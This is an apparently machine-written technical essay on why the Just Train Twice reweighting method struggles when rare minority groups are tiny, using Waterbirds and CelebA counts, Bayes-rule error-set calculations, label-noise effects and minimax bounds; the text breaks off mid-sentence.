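# Why reweighting rare minority examples, as in Just Train Twice, can fail when those examples are scarce

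## How reweighting is meant to protect rare groups

Reweighting makes some examples count more than others when training a classifier. Researchers use it, among other things, to discourage shortcuts. For example, a network trained to recognise animals in photographs may rely on the landscape behind the animal, which works for most pictures but fails for the few with an unusual landscape. Giving those few pictures more weight makes mistakes on them add more to the training error, so the network can reduce that error better by using features of the animal itself.

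Reweighting still requires finding the pictures that need more weight, and labelling them by hand is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) guesses which pictures these are instead. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with the pictures the first got wrong repeated many times. JTT did well on the standard tests of 2021, one of which has only 56 training examples in its smallest group, but it can fail on other data with few minority examples.

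### Shortcuts and groups in Waterbirds

Much of the research on this problem uses an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

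The background predicts the label well in the training data but does not determine whether a bird is a waterbird, so the correlation between background and label is called spurious. A group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the shortcut attribute, here the background, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two are the minority groups. They have few training examples, and their backgrounds suggest the wrong label.

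Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pays no attention to groups. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \cdots + L_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on training example $i$, which grows as the model's prediction for that image gets worse. A rule that used only the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and mislabel the other 240. Because average accuracy barely reflects this failure, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy within any group. They need enough test images from the rare groups to measure it reliably, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. The test set has 642 waterbirds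 on land and 2,255 landbirds on water, according to the counts in *SwordBench* (2026).

Researchers usually pair Waterbirds with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut attribute is gender, because most of the blond people in the collection are women. The table below shows the training counts for both datasets from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and the test accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for ERM.

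| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
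| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |

Group size only partly explains how well ERM does on a group. The shortcut in CelebA links women with blond hair, so non-blond women go against it, yet they are the largest group and ERM does well on them. Landbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by more than three to one, but ERM does about equally badly on both. Blond men are 25 times as numerous as waterbirds on land, and ERM does far worse on them. Blond men do make up a slightly smaller share of their training set, but the two tasks also differ in how hard the label is to read from the image and how easy the shortcut is to learn.

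### A rare class and a rare group

Waterbirds are a fairly rare class, with 1,113 images, or 23% of the training set, and waterbirds on land are a rare group within that class. The standard remedy for a rare class is to give it more weight, but this doesn't change the balance of groups within the class. If every waterbird image receives a weight of 3.3, the two classes have equal total weight. The 56 waterbirds on land then count as about 185 images and the 1,057 on water as about 3,500. The ratio between them is still 19 to 1, and a water background predicts a waterbird as well as before. Jo and colleagues likewise argue that balancing the classes in Waterbirds and CelebA cannot recover the rare groups within each class.

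In some datasets, class imbalance causes most of the difficulty. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, and its shortcut attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. Toxic comments are scarce for every identity, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as methods that use full group labels. A gain on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a method can protect a rare group.

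*Change is Hard* (2023), a taxonomy of shifts between training and test data, lists class imbalance and spurious correlation as separate types, though one dataset can have both. A rare class can also produce shortcuts by accident. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives a simplified calculation for a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the class. The probability that the feature takes the same value in all $n$ examples of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$. With five examples, the probability is one in sixteen, and an image has many features, so some may match by chance. With 56 examples, the probability is negligible for any single feature. In Waterbirds, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into the dataset.

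### The JTT algorithm

The user of JTT chooses two numbers, the length $T$ of the first training run in epochs (passes through the training data) and the upweight factor $\lambda$. The method then runs as follows.

1. Train an identification model on the training set with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Apply this model to the same training set and collect every example that it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
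3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on the new set with ERM.

The training steps use no group labels. Liu and colleagues use them only on a small validation set, to tune $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings for worst-group accuracy.

Repeating examples is a practical way to minimise a weighted loss:

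$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} L_i(\theta) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} L_i(\theta)$$

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$. If all 56 waterbirds on land enter the error set, they count as 5,600 images, more than the 3,498 landbirds on land. The background rule, which has a low training loss under ERM, then has a very high one. In the actual runs, the error set held most of the waterbirds on land and a larger number of images from other groups.

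With $\lambda = 1$, the two sums merge into one over the whole training set. This sum is $n$ times the ERM objective, and the constant factor does not change which parameters minimise it, so JTT reduces to ERM. Liu and colleagues infer that JTT should never do worse than ERM, given a large enough validation set, because a search over $\lambda$ can always choose 1. This guarantee depends on the search, so it does not hold for someone who fixes $\lambda$ in advance or chooses it from a handful of validation images.

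The value of $T$ needs more care because a large modern network can fit its training data perfectly, minority groups included. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds for 300 epochs with ordinary settings, it classified every training image correctly but only 60.0% of the worst group at test time. If this network were the identification model, its error set would be empty, no example would gain weight, and the second run would repeat the first. After one epoch, training accuracy was 86.2% on average and 7.1% in the worst group, so the network's errors did help identify the rare groups. A strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters has a similar effect. With it, average training accuracy reached 97.6%, while the worst group stayed at 35.7%.

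JTT uses both regularization and early stopping, and the right stopping point depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used a strong penalty and a very low learning rate, and they stopped the first model after $T = 60$ epochs, while the final model could train for up to 300. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many images per epoch, they used $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$. Stopping too soon can also reduce worst-group accuracy. When they varied $T$ between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds, this accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and fell on either side, which they attributed to less informative error sets.

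Just Train Twice also found it important to collect the errors once and keep that set fixed. A variant that rebuilt the error set from the final model's own mistakes every 10 epochs reached 77.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when it rebuilt the set every 50 epochs. The paper could not explain why a fixed set works better.

### Group DRO, the comparison with known groups

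To judge how much the guess costs, Liu and colleagues compare JTT with a method that has the group label of every training image. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

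Here $g$ ranges over the groups, the sum is over the training examples in group $g$, and $n_g is the number of those examples. Dividing by $n_g$ keeps group size from affecting the comparison, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. In practice, the algorithm keeps one weight per group and raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, so group DRO is also a form of reweighting.

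Even when the objective treats all groups equally, a small group's loss is estimated from fewer examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that even under the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. They responded by adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. The term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training fits the small group more closely than it would using the measured loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the drop from training to test varied less between groups.

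### The results of 2021

Liu and colleagues reported the following test accuracies. They took the Group DRO figures from Sagawa and colleagues, so those figures include the adjustment for group size.

| Method | Group labels for training images | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
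| JTT | No | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

JTT recovered 14.1 of the 18.8 points of worst-group accuracy that separate ERM from Group DRO on Waterbirds, and 33.9 of the 41.7 on CelebA. Its average accuracy was 4 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds and nearly 8 points lower on CelebA. Liu and colleagues write in the full text of the paper that JTT closes 75% of the gap on average over four datasets, but they put the figure at 85% in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. The 75% figure is more reliable because it matches the accuracies in the paper's table, which show JTT closing between 48% of the gap on a sentence-comparison task and 95% on CivilComments.

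Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler form of reweighting, in which a model trained on examples drawn equally often from each known group. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. JTT came within about two points of that on both datasets, even though it guessed the groups from a model's mistakes instead of using training group labels.

These figures are now dated, but Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) still quote them as the reference results for JTT in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Jo and colleagues list JTT at 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, compared with 90.9% and 90.4% for their own newer reweighting method, which also uses group labels only for validation images.

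The 2021 results showed that a minority group of 56 examples can be large enough for reweighting to work. There is a lower limit, though, because reweighting can only increase the influence of examples already in the training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a separate re-run of Group DRO on Waterbirds, in which worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with all four groups in the training set and 27.6% without the two minority groups. Some benchmarks are close to that limit. Among the datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), one of coloured digits has 13 images in its smallest group, and another has 6. Group size alone is not a reliable guide, since JTT had lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with its 1,387 blond men, than on Waterbirds, with its 56 waterbirds on land.

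## Theory of the first stage: what the error set contains when the minority is tiny

In its second stage, JTT gives extra weight only to the error set, the examples that the identification model misclassified. If that model used only the background, the error set would contain exactly the minority images, which are the ones that need more weight. Real models also misclassify some majority images. When the minority is tiny, even a low error rate across thousands of majority images can mean that most of the error set comes from the majority.

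### The minority share from Bayes' rule

Garg and colleagues calculate what share of the error set the minority should make up. Their method sorts training examples into easy and hard branches of a tree, but like JTT, it starts by collecting the mistakes of a briefly trained model.

In this calculation, $\rho$ is the share of training examples that follow the shortcut, such as landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the minority's share is $1-\rho$. The rate $\epsilon$ is how often the model's prediction departs from the shortcut, and the calculation assumes it is the same in every group.

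With two classes, the model gets a majority example wrong only when it departs from the shortcut, which happens with probability $\epsilon$. For a minority example the shortcut points to the wrong class, so the model errs whenever it follows the shortcut, with probability $1-\epsilon$. Majority errors therefore amount to $\epsilon\rho$ of the training set and minority errors to $(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)$. Bayes' rule divides the second by the sum of the two:

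$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues set $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$. The minority then makes up 72% of the error set, about 14 times its share of the training data. The table below keeps $\epsilon$ at 0.02 and shrinks the minority in a training set of 10,000 examples.

| $\rho$ | Minority examples | Minority errors | Majority errors | Minority share of error set | Enrichment over training data |
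|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 490 | 190 | 72% | 14 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98 | 198 | 33% | 33 times |
| 0.995 | 50 | 49 | 199 | 20% | 40 times |
| 0.999 | 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 5% | 47 times |

As the minority shrinks, the number of majority errors barely changes, so the minority's share of the error set falls toward zero. Enrichment, however, rises toward a ceiling of $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon = 49$. An error set can therefore have high enrichment and still consist almost entirely of majority examples.

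The two kinds of error are equally common when $1-\rho = \epsilon$. The minority makes up more than half of the error set only if its share of the training data, $1-\rho$, is larger than the fraction of examples on which the model departs from the shortcut, $\epsilon$. If the minority is one example in a thousand, the model would have to follow the shortcut on more than 99.9% of examples to meet this condition.

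The formula depends on the minority's share of the training set, not the number of minority examples, so a thousand in a million make up the same 5% of the errors as ten in 10,000. Collecting more majority images can therefore make the error set worse. Fifty minority examples would make up 72% of the errors in a training set of 1,000, but only 20% in a set of 10,000.

The formula assumes that early in training a network follows the simplest predictive feature on almost every example. Garg and colleagues call this simplicity bias, and their departure rate of 0.02 is an example rather than a measurement. After one epoch on Waterbirds, their own first model reached 18.6% test accuracy in its worst group, compared with the 2% that this rate would have given. They also warn that sorting by difficulty fails if the minority is easy to learn. In one of their datasets, the task is to tell whether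 a handwritten digit is above 4, and the digit 8 makes up only 234 of the 43,542 training images. The first model already classified many of the 8s correctly, so some of them went to the easy branch. They add that when classes are severely imbalanced, misrouting a small fraction of a large, easy class can be enough for it to outnumber the real minority among the hard examples.

### Mislabelled majority examples

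The formula also assumes that every recorded label is correct. In an invented example without that assumption, a training set has 10,000 examples, 1% of the labels are flipped at random, and the identification model predicts from the shortcut alone, so that $\epsilon = 0$. If every label were correct, the model's error set would contain exactly the minority examples.

A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" enters the error set because the model predicts "landbird" from the background, which disagrees with the label. A real waterbird on land enters for the same reason. Both images combine a land background with the label "waterbird", and they differ only in the bird, which this model does not use. A mislabelled minority example drops out of the error set because its wrong label agrees with its background.

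| | 100 minority examples | 10 minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled minority examples in the error set | 99 | about 10 |
| Mislabelled majority examples in the error set | 99 | about 100 |
| Mislabelled share of the error set | 50% | 91% |
| Total weight of these minority examples at $\lambda = 50$ | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Total weight of the mislabelled examples at $\lambda = 50$ | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |

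With ten minority examples, the mislabelled images make up 1% of the data but carry about a third of the total weight in the second training run, while the minority carries about 3%.

A noise rate $\eta$ enters this calculation as $\epsilon$ entered the earlier one, so the minority again needs a share larger than $\eta$ to fill most of the error set. Noise does more harm, however, because upweighting a mislabelled majority image teaches the wrong class, whereas upweighting a correctly labelled one still teaches the right class. A mislabelled majority image also doesn't favour the bird over the background, since both point to the true class, not the labelled one. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 99 for 1% noise, the mislabelled landbirds on land outweigh all the correctly labelled ones.

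JTT used $\lambda = 100$ for Waterbirds. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 13.5% with 20% of the labels flipped, far below random guessing. At 10% noise it was still 67.0%, so the reversal took more noise than this arithmetic suggests, probably because a real identification model does not put every mislabelled image in the error set.

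The problem extends beyond models that use only a shortcut. In a simplified setting with binary features and a linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that label noise is more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole. They point out that methods for noisy labels rely on low-loss examples, which are probably clean, while methods for protecting groups favour high-loss examples, which are probably free of the shortcut. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) likewise describes the need to emphasise examples that contradict the shortcut while discarding or downweighting mislabelled ones.

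Methods designed to remove mislabelled examples run into the same confusion. *Late Stopping* (2023) presents one such method and reports that the method cannot completely distinguish mislabelled examples from rare patterns, so it discards a small number of correctly labelled examples from rare subclasses. If the minority has only ten examples, that could be much of the group.

A better identification model does not keep mislabelled examples out of the error set. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that build an error set as JTT does but retrain only the last layer of the network. A model trained with a noise-robust loss is less likely to fit wrong labels, so its predictions disagree with them and the mislabelled examples enter the error set. According to Stromberg and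 colleagues, mislabelled majority examples then dominate the set. One of the methods they examine keeps only the errors with the highest loss, which makes the problem worse because those are the most likely to be mislabelled.

Wrong labels are common enough for this to matter. Oh and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of labels are wrong in some human-annotated image datasets, and Jo and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images. Mislabelling 1.6% of the landbirds on land would produce 56 wrong labels, as many as there are waterbirds on land.

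Jo and colleagues also study label noise that affects only the minority groups, at rates of up to 60%. In the illustration, flipping the labels of six of the ten minority images and no others would leave only four images in the error set. All four would be correctly labeled minority images, but the six mislabeled ones would support the shortcut.

### What JTT's error sets contained

After building the error sets, Liu and colleagues used group labels to see which groups the errors came from. For each dataset, they took the group on which ERM was least accurate and measured recall, the fraction of that group that entered the error set, and precision, the fraction of the error set that belonged to that group. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

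| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall | Error set as share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | about 11% |

In every dataset, the error set included most of the worst group, but that group made up only a small part of the set. Precision here counts only the worst group, while the formula counts all examples that contradict the shortcut, so a fair test needs the breakdown by group. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. A recall of 87.5% means the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These were 19.1% of the set, so it held about 257 images. The other counts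 below are estimates from the enrichment figures.

| Group | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of error set | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | about 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | about 69 | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | about 4 | 1% | 0.1% |

The two minority groups made up about 46% of the error set, well below the 72% in the example by Garg and colleagues. No single value of $\epsilon$ fits these counts, because the model's predictions disagreed with the background on about 3% of majority images but about half of minority images. Setting $\epsilon$ to 3% in the formula gives a minority share of 63%, which is too high because the model had already learned to classify many landbirds on water correctly.

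More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and a model that is unsure about an image can reduce its average loss by predicting the more common class. The error rates fit this explanation. The model got 88% of waterbirds on land wrong, where both the background and the class frequencies point to "landbird". It made very few errors on landbirds on land, where both cues are right. Error rates for birds on water, where the cues conflict, were in between. Liu and colleagues also found that removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

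Class imbalance had an even larger effect on CelebA, where blond women made up about three quarters of the error set although they follow the shortcut. The formula does not describe this dataset. Only 55% of the training images are blond women or non-blond men, so with $\epsilon = 0.02$ the formula would give a minority share of 98%. Its assumption fails because gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour. Calling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right for 55% of the images, while calling nobody blond would be right for 85%. If the identification model called nobody blond, the error set would be all 24,267 blond people, and 5.7% of them would be men, which is not far below the measured share of 9.4%.

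On CivilComments, the error set consisted almost entirely of toxic comments. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data for each of the eight identities, while non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. The identification model's mistakes therefore picked out the rare class but barely distinguished the groups within it.

In MultiNLI, the sentence-comparison task, the label indicates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are the shortcut because they often appear in contradictions. The first model misclassified about 30% of the training pairs, so its error set contained difficult pairs from every group. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. MultiNLI is also the dataset on which JTT closed the smallest part of the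 gap to Group DRO.

JTT still improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, so it can work with an impure error set. But if the Waterbirds training set had only five waterbirds on land and all four groups' error rates stayed the same, about four of those five images would enter an error set of roughly 210, making up 2% of it.

### When the error set is almost empty

An identification model can also make too few mistakes, as the Waterbirds network that fitted every training image would have. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) observes that this happens even when training accuracy is only close to 100%. Methods that depend on those mistakes therefore cannot repair a fully trained model unless earlier checkpoints are available.

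In the Bayes calculation, the model misclassifies a minority example with probability $1-\epsilon$ because it follows the shortcut. A network that memorises individual images can still use the background to classify the majority while also learning the recorded label of each exception. The minority examples then no longer appear in the error set, even though the network still relies on the shortcut.

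The error set can lose minority examples gradually. The training accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Waterbirds under a strong penalty imply about 115 errors, of which 36 were waterbirds on land. Precision was higher than in JTT's error set after 60 epochs (31% against 19%), but recall was lower (64% against 88%). The two studies used different batch sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how an error set with a larger share of minority images can still contain fewer of them.

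Training therefore has to stop after the model has learned most of the majority but before it has memorised the minority. A smaller minority makes the first condition stricter. With ten minority examples in 10,000, the minority fills half of the error set only if fewer than about ten majority errors remain and the network has not yet fitted any of the ten minority images. The theory does not guarantee that such a point exists. When tuning JTT, Liu and colleagues chose from 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds and from one and two on the other datasets. Jo and colleagues add that even with clean labels, the selected examples vary with the training procedure.

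Finding a good stopping point also requires validation images with group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy, they typically got weaker penalties and longer training, conditions under which the first-stage model makes few or no training errors. Worst-group accuracy was then 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary ERM on both. Tuning for worst-group accuracy still worked with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images. With a twentieth, about 60 images across all four groups, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

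## Theory of the second stage: what weights can and cannot do with few examples

The second training run can fail even if the identification model produces a perfect error set, with every minority example, no majority examples and no wrong labels. The weight $\lambda$ makes the minority count for more in the loss, but it adds no new images, and the weighting may end up having no effect on a network large enough to fit every training image.

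### Signal and sampling noise

Each training step follows the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. For a single parameter, suppose that minority example $i$ contributes a gradient of $\mu + e_i$. Here $\mu$ is the average over all the images that the group could have contained, and $e_i$ is the amount by which this image differs from that average. If the group has $m$ examples, each with weight $\lambda$, together they contribute

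$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\mu + e_i) = \lambda m \mu + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i$$

The first term is the signal. The second is sampling noise, which comes from the accident of which images ended up in the training set. Independent deviations partly cancel, so if each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise has a typical size of $\lambda \sqrt{m}\,\sigma$. Dividing signal by noise gives

$$\frac{\lambda m \mu}{\lambda \sqrt{m}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

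The weight $\lambda$ cancels out of the ratio. With 56 images of waterbirds on land, the ratio is about 7.5 times that of a single image, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 100, and doubling the ratio would take 224 images. If bamboo happens to stand behind an unusually large number of the 56 birds, a weight of 100 strengthens the link between bamboo and waterbirds as much as the link between bills and waterbirds.

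The weight $\lambda$ changes the balance between groups. It multiplies the minority's signal by $\lambda$ but its noise variance by $\lambda^2$, so as $\lambda$ grows, the minority soon contributes most of the noise in the total gradient.

### Effective sample size

A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size. For examples with weights $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

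This is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, if all examples are equally noisy. The table gives its values for Waterbirds, with weight $\lambda$ on the 56 waterbirds on land and weight 1 on the other 4,739 images.

| $\lambda$ | Minority share of total weight | Minority share of noise variance | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4,795 |
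| 10 | 11% | 54% | 2,716 |
| 50 | 37% | 97% | 393 |
| 100 | 54% | 99% | 189 |
| 1,000 | 92% | almost 100% | 66 |

At $\lambda = 100$, the weights add up to 10,339 and their squares to 564,739, so the effective sample size is $10{,}339^2 / 564{,}739 \approx 189$. It falls toward 56 as $\lambda$ grows. JTT's actual error set on Waterbirds had about 257 images, which spreads the weight over more images and gives an effective sample size of about 355 at $\lambda = 100$.

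Upweighting can be worthwhile even though it makes the average less precise, because 73% of the unweighted average describes landbirds on land. JTT used $\lambda = 100$ and still gained 14 points of worst-group accuracy. The calculation also treats the groups as unrelated, but a network can learn from waterbirds on water much of what it needs to recognise waterbirds on land.

### A lower bound set by the minority count

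In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) studied how well any method could do, including methods more sophisticated than weighting. In their setting, each input $x$ is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are two classes. The learner receives $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority and $n_{\text{min}}$ minority examples and knows which group each example belongs to. Test examples come equally from both groups.

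They measure excess risk, which is a classifier's test error minus the lowest error any classifier could achieve. The minimax excess risk is the smallest excess risk that a method can guarantee across every data distribution in a stated class.

In one version of the problem, called label shift, the groups are the two classes themselves. Chatterji and colleagues assume only that the density of $x$ within each class changes gradually, with a slope of at most 1. They prove that

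$$\text{minimax excess risk} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{600\, n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}$$

The number of majority examples does not appear. The best prediction at each $x$ depends on which class has the higher density there. Unlimited majority data would reveal the majority density exactly, but the minority density can be estimated only from minority examples.

A simple undersampling method achieves the same rate. It discards majority examples at random until the groups are equal in size, divides the interval into $K$ bins and predicts the more common label in each bin. Binning blurs changes in density within each bin, which causes an error of order $1/K$. Each bin contains about $n_{\text{min}}/K$ examples, which causes noise of order $\sqrt{K/n_{\text{min}}}$. The two are equal when $K = n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$, and the excess risk is then of order $1/n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$. In the worst case, therefore,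 no reweighting scheme can beat undersampling by more than a constant factor.

Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. But its constant is so small that with 56 minority examples it guarantees an excess error of only 0.04 percentage points. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the problem gets harder as minority examples become scarcer than for predicting accuracy.

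Shortcut problems are closer to the other version in the paper, group-covariate shift. Here an input has the same relation to its label in both groups, but the groups differ in which inputs are common. The overlap $\tau$ is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. For distributions with an overlap of at least $\tau$, the bound becomes

$$\text{minimax excess risk} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{200\,\bigl(n_{\text{min}}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\tau\bigr)^{1/3}}$$

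The expression in the large brackets acts as a count of useful examples. For the 240 minority and 4,555 majority images of Waterbirds, it is 480 at zero overlap, about 2,640 at an overlap of one half and 4,795 at full overlap. Majority images start to matter once $\tau$ exceeds $n_{\text{min}}/n_{\text{maj}}$, which is about 5% here. A waterbird in a forest has little in common with the majority images when compared pixel by pixel. But if a network has already learned features that describe the bird and leave out the background, the overlap in those features can be large, which may help explain why 56 images were enough for JTT.

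The other way around the bound is to know something about how the groups differ. Chatterji and colleagues assume only gradual change and say that a method must use further structure to beat undersampling. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that some extra knowledge is necessary even to beat chance. For any algorithm that sees only inputs and labels, they construct a family of tasks that differ only in how the shortcut relates to the label. A single predictor is 90% accurate on every task in the family, but the algorithm, after training on one task, does no better than chance on at least one other. In JTT, the extra knowledge is the assumption that the first model's mistakes come from the shortcut.

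Chatterji and colleagues also tested their prediction on photographs of cats and dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised the accuracy of weighted networks by about 6 points, while adding only cats produced little or no gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. The test is small and covers class imbalance without a deliberate shortcut, but its results agree with the theory. Real data can have more structure than the theory's worst case, though. In earlier results that the paper collects, undersampling reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 78.0% for the best method, so the discarded sentence pairs contained useful information.

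### Weights on examples that the network already fits

The minimax bound does not account for how a network is trained. A small model cannot classify every training example correctly, so the example weights determine which mistakes it makes. A large network can interpolate, meaning that it fits every training example, and then there are no training mistakes to shift from some examples to others.

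Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and that number. They trained the network nine times with each of 17 weightings and used the majority vote of the nine runs as that weighting's label for each test image. On an average test image, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

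The effect of the weights faded slowly, and the models began to converge only long after they had reached perfect training accuracy. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase task the most extreme weights took more than 100 to lose their influence. A penalty on large parameters preserved part of the effect, while dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. When Byrd and Lipton removed training images from one class, the network's predictions shifted toward the other class, and weighting the loss did not shift them back.

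The usual loss for classification explains much of this. Let $z$ be an example's margin, a score that is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ for large margins. A weight then changes it to

$$\lambda e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln \lambda)}$$

Multiplying an example's loss by 100 is equivalent to reducing its margin by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Once a model fits every example, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, which increases all the margins without limit. The fixed reduction of 4.6 therefore eventually has no effect on the decision boundary.

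For a linear classifier on separable data (data that a linear boundary can classify perfectly), gradient descent on this loss converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples. JTT applies its weights by repeating images, and copies of an image lie at the same point, so they cannot change where the widest gap is. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the maximum-margin result to classifiers whose constant terms learn at a different rate from their other parameters.

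### Memorising the minority and keeping the shortcut

A weightless solution would do no harm if it relied on the bird. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, show why it may rely on the background instead. Their linear model gives each example a label $y$ and a shortcut attribute $a$, both either $1$ or $-1$. The attribute equals the label in the majority and is its opposite in the minority. The input has three parts:

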